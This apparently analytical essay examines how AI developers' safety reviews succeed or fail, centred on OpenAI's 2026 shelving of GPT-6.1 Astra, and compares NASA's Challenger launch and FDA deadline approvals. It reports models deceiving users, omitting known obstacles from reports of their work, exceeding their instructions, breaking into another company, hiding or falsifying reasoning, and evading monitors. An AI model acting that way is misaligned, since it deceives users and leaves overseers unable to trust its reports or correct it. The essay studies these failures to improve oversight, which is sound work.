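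Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, including one in which its search tool is broken. The two evaluations may well have been tests like these.

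The faults were partly tied to an improvement, so OpenAI could not simply remove them and keep everything else. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. An agent that stops to ask permission will finish fewer tasks unaided, so training that rewards finishing can easily discourage asking.

None of these accounts names the person who made the decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes it to concerns that researchers raised. We therefore don't know whether the safety staff had to overcome resistance from the product team or everyone agreed. If nobody wanted to launch the model, we can learn little from the case about what happens when an executive does.

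After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception could block a launch. The decision fits that promise, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of OpenAI acting on it.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks later. By then the company was describing the GPT-6.1 decision as a delay that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to the Brazilian report *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026).

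GPT-6.1's replacement may have a fault similar to one of the two that led OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Outsiders could tell only if OpenAI published scores for GPT-6.1 and its replacement on the same tests.

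Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

### The end of the September training pause

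The training pause that followed the 20 September incident was separate, since OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Frontier training now runs without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition, and it announced the restart about three weeks after it happened.

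### What differed from earlier launches

OpenAI's reviewers had less influence over two earlier launches, the original GPT-4o release in May 2024 and the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, than over the two Astra decisions.

| | GPT-4o | April 2025 update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent public incident | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Older model to offer instead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
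| Published threshold for the risk in question | Yes | No | Yes | None known |
| Worrying test result before launch | None reported | No, only testers' doubts | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Launched on schedule | Launched, then withdrawn | Delayed, then released with limits | Shelved |

Having a substitute product cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI had one every time. In 2024 it had an earlier version of GPT-4o that staff had already tested. A substitute surely makes a delay easier, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month when OpenAI shelved its successor. But OpenAI launched the sycophantic update even though hundreds of millions of people were already using its predecessor.

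A published threshold doesn't explain it either. The Preparedness Framework covered both GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, yet GPT-4o's testers got no more than a week. They reported no dangerous result, so we can't know whether the framework would have stopped that launch. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on deception and scope, for which OpenAI is not known to have published a limit. The threshold probably made the August decision faster. Staff didn't have to argue about whether such hacking ability mattered, and OpenAI announced restrictions within a day of reaching its conclusion.

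The public incident, the political attention and the worrying results are much harder to separate because they occurred together in 2026. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's early results as reasons for slowing down in August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) connected the training pause to the breach.

Two earlier cases suggest that a developer doesn't need a recent disaster like the breach to hold a model back. In July 2025, a year before the breach, OpenAI postponed a downloadable model for extra safety checks because, Sam Altman said, the company could not take it back after release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, also before the breach.

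However, a worse test score does not always hold up a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 despite some worse scores on forbidden content, after judging some of the failures minor. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so it could hardly have dismissed a new model exceeding its instructions as minor. The breach may therefore have mattered mainly because it made the test results look more serious. If so, the severity of the findings and the recent incident were not really separate causes.

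The American government had already asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and officials were to approve each customer during the trial period, according to TVN24's *Bilion albo nic. OpenAI może opóźnić debiut na giełdzie*, which relays reports by Reuters and The Information. After the breach, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to a report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu. There is no sign that the government ordered either Astra decision, but a company may slow down voluntarily because it expects to be ordered to if it doesn't.

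The GPT-6.1 announcement came one day before both a White House meeting with AI executives and OpenAI's annual developer conference. The meeting might suggest that OpenAI wanted to look responsible, but the company would presumably have liked to show a new model at the conference. Dated records of the decision would help settle whether either event influenced it.

OpenAI also had no public launch date to meet. It would not give one for GPT-6 Astra even on 1 September, and the October plan for GPT-6.1 became widely known only when the company dropped it. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had reportedly invited staff to the launch party before testing began. Not announcing a date is one of the few favourable conditions that a company can create whenever it likes.

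OpenAI still had commercial reasons to hurry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers, and by November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman had joined Anthropic's chief executive in calling for slower development, which may have eased the fear of falling behind, but the two companies were still competing. Review can apparently delay or stop a release despite production pressure, at least when the findings are measurable and the company has just seen the consequences of ignoring such findings.

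### Models already in use inside the company

Holding back a release protects the people who would have used the product, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model does during training, testing or work for the company's own staff. A check before release would not have covered the research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and the September incident. The published reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra concern ChatGPT and Codex customers and don't establish whether OpenAI's own staff could keep using the model.

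OpenAI has added an earlier check, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, as a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This may matter more than any restriction on customers, because it applies before staff give the model real work. The overview doesn't give a pass mark or say who can make an exception.

Such a check can't remove all the risk, since testers have to run a model to find out how it behaves. The sensible course is to start with small, isolated runs and allow more access as the evidence improves. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it continued smaller training runs while the largest was on hold.

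Once staff are using a model, safety depends heavily on monitoring. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these tests were mostly artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the company was relying more on monitors as they became less reliable. According to Inc. Russia, it has since introduced a system called Control Room for watching models' internal work and stopping it quickly.

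In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that the problem was growing. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that many employees doubted these could ever be released safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use or stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

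An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that staff have these doubts.

The number of sources makes it likely that the debate is real, but it is weaker evidence about the models, because the article gives no test results and outsiders cannot examine the systems. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI began offering another version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed on 22 November that the industry limit the most powerful systems until it could control them reliably, but the proposal did not commit any company to stop. IBTimes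 UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

Keeping the best models inside the companies would reduce misuse by customers, but outsiders would learn less about them. Companies publish system cards and the transparency reports required by state law when they release a model, so a company that shelves a dangerous model may disclose less about it than about a safer one it sells.

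Internal use also carries a risk that withholding a product does little to reduce. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 is OpenAI's first release with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI can use that ability in its own research whether or not it sells the model.

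## How one weakness disables the next check

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests produced a bad result in time and the people who received that result acted on it. In the cases that went wrong, the companies usually also had several checks, but an early failure left the people running a later check with too little time, too little information or no apparent reason to look for a problem. The table compares seven of these cases.

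| Case | What the company added | Existing routine it met | What failed first | Later check this weakened | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing trial in India, 2022 | A safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI | Small trials of new search features | Microsoft did not send the model to the board | The board's review, which came after people had used the model | The board approved the trial late |
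| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risks | A fixed launch date | Testers had about a week | The advisory group's analysis of the results | OpenAI promised more time for later tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A promise to publish safety reports | Releases labelled "experimental" | Google published no report with the release | Scrutiny by outside experts | Google had later model cards ready by launch day |
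| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Safety tests and sessions with expert testers | A/B tests of what users like | No test measured sycophancy | The testers' warning, which had no score behind it | OpenAI added sycophancy tests |
| Meta's automated reviews, 2025 | Risk review of product changes | More than a thousand changes a month | Product teams supply the facts and may leave some out | Automated decisions and audits that rely on those facts | Meta also scans proposals and code |
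| Anthropic's hacking tests, April 2026 | Tests of dangerous abilities | Work with an outside supplier | Nobody checked that the internet was cut off | The search for break-ins, which began only in July | Testers check the connection before every test |
| OpenAI's hacking test, July 2026 | Tests of dangerous abilities | Security staff's handling of alerts | Sightings in May did not reach the responsible leaders | The July response, which treated a break-in as a software fault | Compulsory monitoring and a duty to pause after severe alerts |

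The links between one failure and the next are partly inferred, because the companies have rarely explained them. The row for Meta describes a weakness in the procedure, not a known accident.

In most of these cases, the trouble began before reviewers had any results to judge, with a decision about whether the model would go to review, how long testers would have, or what they would measure. The final reviewers then received a file that reported no problems, which would look much the same whether the model was safe or had not been tested properly.

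*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes AI failures that "degrade correction" by weakening the people and institutions that would otherwise catch errors. It points out that human review may exist only in name if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The paper has no data to show how often this happens, but its argument fits several of the cases. For example, GPT-4o's testers lacked time, and the people who doubted the April 2025 update lacked evidence.

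### How the damage spreads

A deadline can hinder the people who interpret test results more than those who run the tests. OpenAI's preparedness team could rehearse its GPT-4o tests, but the Safety Advisory Group could do much less to prepare, because its job was to analyse results that did not exist yet. A group in this position may receive an odd score without the follow-up tests that would explain it.

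The group also can't tell from the scores alone how thoroughly the testers looked for problems. A model that passes after six weeks of probing may have the same scores as one that passes after a week. Testers could provide some of the missing information by listing what they would have tried with more time.

Exempting a release from review leaves later checks with no record to use. For example, anyone who wanted to learn from Microsoft's trial in India before the wider launch of Bing's chatbot would probably have had no review file to consult.

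Missing records can also make exemptions look safer than they are. Suppose a company exempts 100 small releases in a year and five of them cause problems. Unless someone links those problems to the exemptions, the company will count problems only among the releases it reviewed. Managers relying on these incomplete figures could reasonably conclude that they should exempt more releases.

This temptation exists in other fields. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay about safety procedures at AI companies, relays an account from someone who had worked in a biology laboratory, who said that laboratory leaders generally try to get their labs into the lowest safety category they can argue for. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but the incentive is the same as with "experimental" models.

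A passed test can also lead people to discount a later warning, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update. Some discounting is correct, since a good result is evidence of safety, but it is hard to know how much to discount.

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 candidate models have a serious flaw, and a test catches 80% of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. Then 20 flawed models pass along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being flawed. If testers rush the test and it catches only 30%, 70 flawed models pass and the chance is about 7%. If the test can't detect the flaw at all, every model passes and the chance is 10%, the same as before the test.

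On sycophancy, OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update were like the last of these. A committee that treats every pass as a pass from the good test will dismiss a tester's doubts too easily. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related problem, "calibration debt", in which people come to rely on a system more than the evidence justifies because it has usually worked. They write about users of AI tools, but the same could happen to a launch committee that has seen many good scores in a row.

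Finally, repairing one check can take staff and time from others that already work. The clearest example is an original rule rather than a repair. Anthropic has said that its three-month testing interval led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

Adding a test to fix a weakness also weakens the existing tests if the company doesn't add time. A team with 15 working days for three tests can spend five days on each. If the company adds a fourth test after an accident, the team has less than four days for each, so it examines every older risk less closely. Automation may save some of this time, or the company can delay the launch or openly drop an older test.

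The 2023 essay also predicts that employees who don't believe in a risk will try to get around new safety procedures or meet them only on paper. It adds that many security procedures are for show and that engineers have sometimes had bad experiences with overzealous testing, so some of their distrust is reasonable.

Some repairs weaken another check even when they take up no one's time. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether to stop a training run themselves because they expected an automatic shutdown.

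### An illustration with four checks

A deadline can weaken several checks at once, even if none of them affects the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail because they share a weakness. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much protection a company can lose this way.

Suppose a company has four checks, and each misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss the same flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so fewer than two serious flaws in a thousand would reach users.

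Now suppose that 30% of launches are rushed, and that each check misses 70% of flaws in a rushed launch. Assume that flaws are equally common in rushed and unrushed launches.

| | Share of launches | Chance that one check misses a flaw | Chance that all four miss it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | 70% | 20% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Rushed schedule | 30% | 70% | 24.01% | 7.20% |
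| All launches | 100% | 35% on average | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The share of flaws that reach users is 0.7 × 0.2⁴ + 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.0011 + 0.0720 = 0.0731, or about 7.3%. That is more than 45 times the rate without rushed launches, and rushed launches account for over 98% of the flaws that reach users.

The company could easily fail to notice. If it studies each check separately, it will correctly find that each misses 35% of flaws on average. If it then multiplies these rates as if the checks were independent, it will conclude that 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of flaws get past all four, when the true figure is almost five times that.

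Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the wrong result here, because a miss by one check makes it more likely that the launch was rushed. Rushed launches account for 60% of the flaws that the first check misses. The second check therefore misses 50% of those flaws, not 35%, and the miss rate rises again for the third and fourth checks.

A company could look for this pattern by planting known flaws in candidate models and recording which checks catch them. If the second check does worse on the flaws the first one missed, the checks share a weakness. To learn how deadlines affect the checks, the company would have to do this during real launches, since staff won't be rushed during an exercise in a quiet week.

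The same numbers can be used to compare remedies.

| Change | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Halve each check's miss rate on a normal schedule | 7.2% |
| Add a fifth check with the same weakness | 5.1% |
| Halve the share of rushed launches | 3.7% |
| Protect one of the four checks from the rush | 2.2% |

Improving tests for launches on a normal schedule hardly helps, because almost all the damage happens in rushed launches. Protecting one existing check from deadline pressure helps more than adding a fifth check under the same pressure. Developers could, for example, give testers a fixed period before launch.

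The size of these effects depends on the invented rates, and actual results could be better or worse. Reviewers who know that a launch is rushed may concentrate on the greatest dangers, and a fallback plan like OpenAI's for GPT-4o gives them an alternative. But hurried engineers probably create more flaws. Whether or not a launch is rushed, checks can also all miss the same problem, as when none of OpenAI's automated tests covered sycophancy.

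### What staff described in 2022 and 2023

The seven company cases became public because something went wrong or someone complained, so they are a poor guide to how often checks fail together. Two interview studies are a better guide because the researchers recruited people for the work they did, whether or not their company had had an accident.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also observed about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022.

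For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based AI ethics staff from eight companies between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. In both studies, "ethics" covered matters such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, and the later study also included red teaming.

Both groups of researchers found that deadlines limited what reviewers could change. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly but said they had no time because they had to launch. Others said that teams often came to them only after training a model, when a serious objection meant a scramble. One manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that the manager's team sometimes did not know the release dates, which made long reviews hard to plan.

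More time would not have fixed every review. Before one major launch, an applied scientist had three months to look for problems, far longer than GPT-4o's testers had, but someone told the scientist in advance that the team's findings did not matter. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, and the case is a much clearer example of decoupling than anything known about GPT-4o.

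Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike a measurement, a fix may delay the product or remove a feature. A company can therefore add a lot of testing while giving the testers little influence over what it releases.

Both studies also contain some support for the other ways damage spreads. One participant approved of marketing a new technology as very experimental, because users would then expect mistakes and the company could release it more easily. Reviewers themselves may therefore welcome the "experimental" label.

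A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said that launches went through review and that fairness problems rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have disagreed with them, but his answer suggests that having one review can become a reason not to seek another.

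Work on one risk also took resources from others. Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues that their teams had turned to legal compliance, which left too few staff for tasks such as explaining models' decisions to users. At one company, staff added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. The researchers took this as a sign that nobody had tested the list rigorously.

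One weakness does not always disable the next check. At companies with established release procedures, product teams expected the review and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Senior leaders appeared to read the files closely, and some questioned whether teams had picked the most flattering data. Reviewers could also require essential changes before a release. These early, compulsory reviews with attentive readers seem to have held up fairly well.

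Neither study can show how many flaws got through. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Most of those who agreed had to persuade product teams as part of their jobs, and they may have remembered refusals better than routine successes. Both studies also keep most employers anonymous, so they could describe some of the same companies.

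The interviews are also old for this subject. The last took place in July 2023, two months before Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy and five months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Those policies set capability thresholds, which give reviewers a clear target, at least for the dangers they cover. Many of the interviewees lacked such a target. When they showed engineers a fairness test, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

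Newer laws may also have helped. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule executives, however much they disagreed. But neither the safety frameworks nor the state laws guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, so time pressure, the kind of pressure both studies describe most clearly, could have persisted.

### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's defence

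David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, almost the whole period since those interviews. The Indian Express reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He then resigned, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems early and correcting them in use, which he called trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

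A former OpenAI employee wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that ordinary human mistakes don't lead to disaster. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reports him saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience in aircraft or reactor safety. If he was right, the company may have had few people trained to look for weaknesses that several safeguards share.

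OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring so it could catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

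Defenders of iterative deployment argue more broadly that no laboratory test can predict everything millions of people will do with a model. They say gradual release lets the developer learn how people use it while models are still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable. OpenAI made part of this argument after the sycophancy episode.

The defence has some support from people who did not speak for OpenAI. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants accepted a "release and review" approach because nobody could foresee or fix every problem beforehand. Some thought a company had to see how people used a product, and that waiting could be overly cautious. The participants' agreement is some evidence for the defence because their job was to find fault with products.

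But some of the same interviews weaken the defence. A few participants who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had known before a release about problems that later dominated the news, and that nobody had made fixing them a priority. In such cases the developer learns little from the release except how angry the public will be. OpenAI's staff had likewise discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

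Robinson's evidence is strongest on how the pace of launches affected the safety reports, because he was in charge of them and was criticising a process he had helped to run. The incidents that news outlets cite from his essay, such as the Hugging Face breach, were already public, so the essay mainly adds an experienced insider's judgement of them. He published it five days after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that is the best evidence for the company's claim that it holds models back.

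OpenAI would probably accept that iterative deployment leads to errors. The disagreement is over whether those errors will stay small and whether the company can correct them before it builds something more dangerous. Iterative deployment works best when a fault is easy to see and reverse, as the absurd flattery was. The Hugging Face breach was neither easy to see nor easy to reverse, and it happened during a test, so a gradual release to customers could not have limited the harm.

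Robinson's remedy of adding layers helps only if the layers do not fail together. In the example with four checks, adding a fifth with the same weakness left most of the problem in place. He also warned, according to Engadget, that the latest models may recognise when their behaviour is being tested and act differently in use. This would be a common-cause failure, because a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass every test of that kind, even if the testers had no deadline.

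That may be why Robinson asked for more than redundancy. Mint reports that he wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and wanted it before developers create significantly more capable systems. Nobody knows how long that science would take, so his proposal could delay those systems for a very long time. OpenAI's approach avoids the delay but relies on tests that Robinson thinks a model might learn to pass.

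Changing the culture of a large organisation is also slow. The 2023 essay on safety procedures cites an Iowa hospital group that reported far fewer serious accidents after eight years of changes to its management and culture, though the essay's author was not sure whether to believe the figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought changing OpenAI from the inside was nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

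Turnover may make it harder still. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations cut off ethics staff from the knowledge and personal contacts they relied on. One intern had three managers in three months. Mint reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, had left before Robinson resigned, and that the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers over the handling of sensitive information. Whatever the reasons for each departure, the remaining staff had fewer experienced colleagues to consult about a vague worry.

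OpenAI's record of repairs partly supports both sides. Its restrictions failed again in September 2026, less than a month after it announced its response to the Hugging Face breach, when an agent set out to question a chatbot. This time monitoring caught the agent quickly and the harm was small. OpenAI had evidently learned something from the breach, but it was still learning by letting safeguards fail, and it was lucky that the agent's goal was not more harmful.

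## Safety review in government agencies, and how companies differ

David Robinson wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where a government agency oversees safety. Agencies don't sell the products they review, and a serious accident usually leads to a public inquiry. But agencies have hurried reviews, missed warnings and delegated safety checks to the people they were supposed to oversee. Three American cases are documented well enough to compare with the AI companies: the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the approval of new drugs since 1992, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

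### Challenger and the burden of proof

NASA both ran the shuttle programme and judged whether each flight was safe, so it resembled an AI developer more than an outside regulator. Its flight readiness review began with the contractors, who certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. Managers at NASA's centres checked this work and reported to the shuttle programme's manager. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight chaired a final review, and a management team met the day before launch.

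The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had gone through all these steps before Challenger's last flight. The reviews produced several inches of paper with no mention of the problem that destroyed the shuttle, the failure of rubber O-rings to seal the joints of the booster rockets against hot gas. Gas had damaged or leaked past the O-rings in the main joints on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last.

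In July 1985, after unusually bad damage to a similar joint, NASA's booster office put a "launch constraint" on the next flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters, then waived the constraint six times in a row. He testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem, but the commission found that the senior officials in the review didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

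On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared this to trying to block a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

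George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy was widely quoted as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that the quotation was out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

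Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

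Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the reversal until several days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, showed through his questions why the engineers could never have met this standard. Five of the seals held in the cold, so anyone who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that the risk was higher than on earlier flights, and they didn't know by how much. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position before the sycophantic update of April 2025, when they had doubts but no score to support them.

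NASA could stop a launch that week. Its managers faced several weather-related warnings, including one about ice on the launch pad. The table compares how they treated three of the others.

| Warning | Rule | What the managers did |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crosswinds on 27 January | An established weather limit | Called off that day's launch |
| Rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters | A limit that required discussion but did not stop a launch | Told the programme manager, who went ahead |
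| O-rings colder than on any earlier flight | No launch limit for the temperature of the joint | Settled the matter among themselves and did not tell the programme manager |

The schedule was the same for all three, so production pressure cannot be the whole explanation. It helped when someone had written down a limit before the argument began, as OpenAI had for hacking ability when it slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. But the warnings also differed in how long a delay they would cause. The wind would probably drop within a day, whereas Mulloy feared that a minimum of 53°F could hold up launches for months.

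No one thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before the Challenger launch, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program". The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle safety, and another spent a tenth. At the centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

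In 1983 NASA had also dropped a rule that project managers must report flight safety problems to the programme manager. Under that rule, the problem might have reached senior managers. A safety director had proposed the change, and later explained that he wanted to streamline the system now that the shuttle was in its operational phase.

Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Waivers were a formal procedure, and before each flight, engineers had given technical reasons for accepting the damage. But according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission found that staff had missed dangerous trends because they ignored elementary rules, while the agency cut back safety programmes.

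The commission's finding that NASA had carried out the readiness review as prescribed partly supports Vaughan. But the commission also cited a rule that project offices must tell the programme manager about launch constraints, and nobody outside the booster centre had heard of the constraint in this case. Vaughan's account better explains how engineers came to accept the damage flight by flight, but it seems too generous about how the information stopped reaching senior managers.

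### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Until 1992 it had no deadlines, and critics complained it was too slow. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for urgently needed ones. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law required the agency to meet the deadlines, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

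In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later received a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

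The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the study's comparison group were unusual.

Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures, which show safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and in 5% of 226 others. Those 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides probably counted deadlines differently.

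Researchers often express such a comparison as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| | Near a deadline | Other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 14% | 3% | (14/86) ÷ (3/97) = 5.3 |
| As corrected | 15% | 5% | (15/85) ÷ (5/95) = 3.4 |

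This calculation uses rounded percentages and does not adjust for other differences between the drugs. The correction lowered the ratio by more than a third but did not remove the link. However, the corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying three of the 13 would reduce 15% to 11%.

A later study with more data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped to about a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak for those drugs moved too.

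They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs that the agency approved under the deadlines. Those it approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black box warning, which would raise a 5% risk to about 15%, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. These drugs also had more safety alerts. Their makers discontinued some dosage forms slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

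These results do not prove that haste caused the harm, because reviewers may spend longer on drugs that worry them. Such drugs would then tend to be approved near the deadline even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with ones the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed, and still found a link between approval near the deadline and harm.

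Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). After cleaning the data and including such variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so he had an interest in defending the agency but also good reason to know its records.

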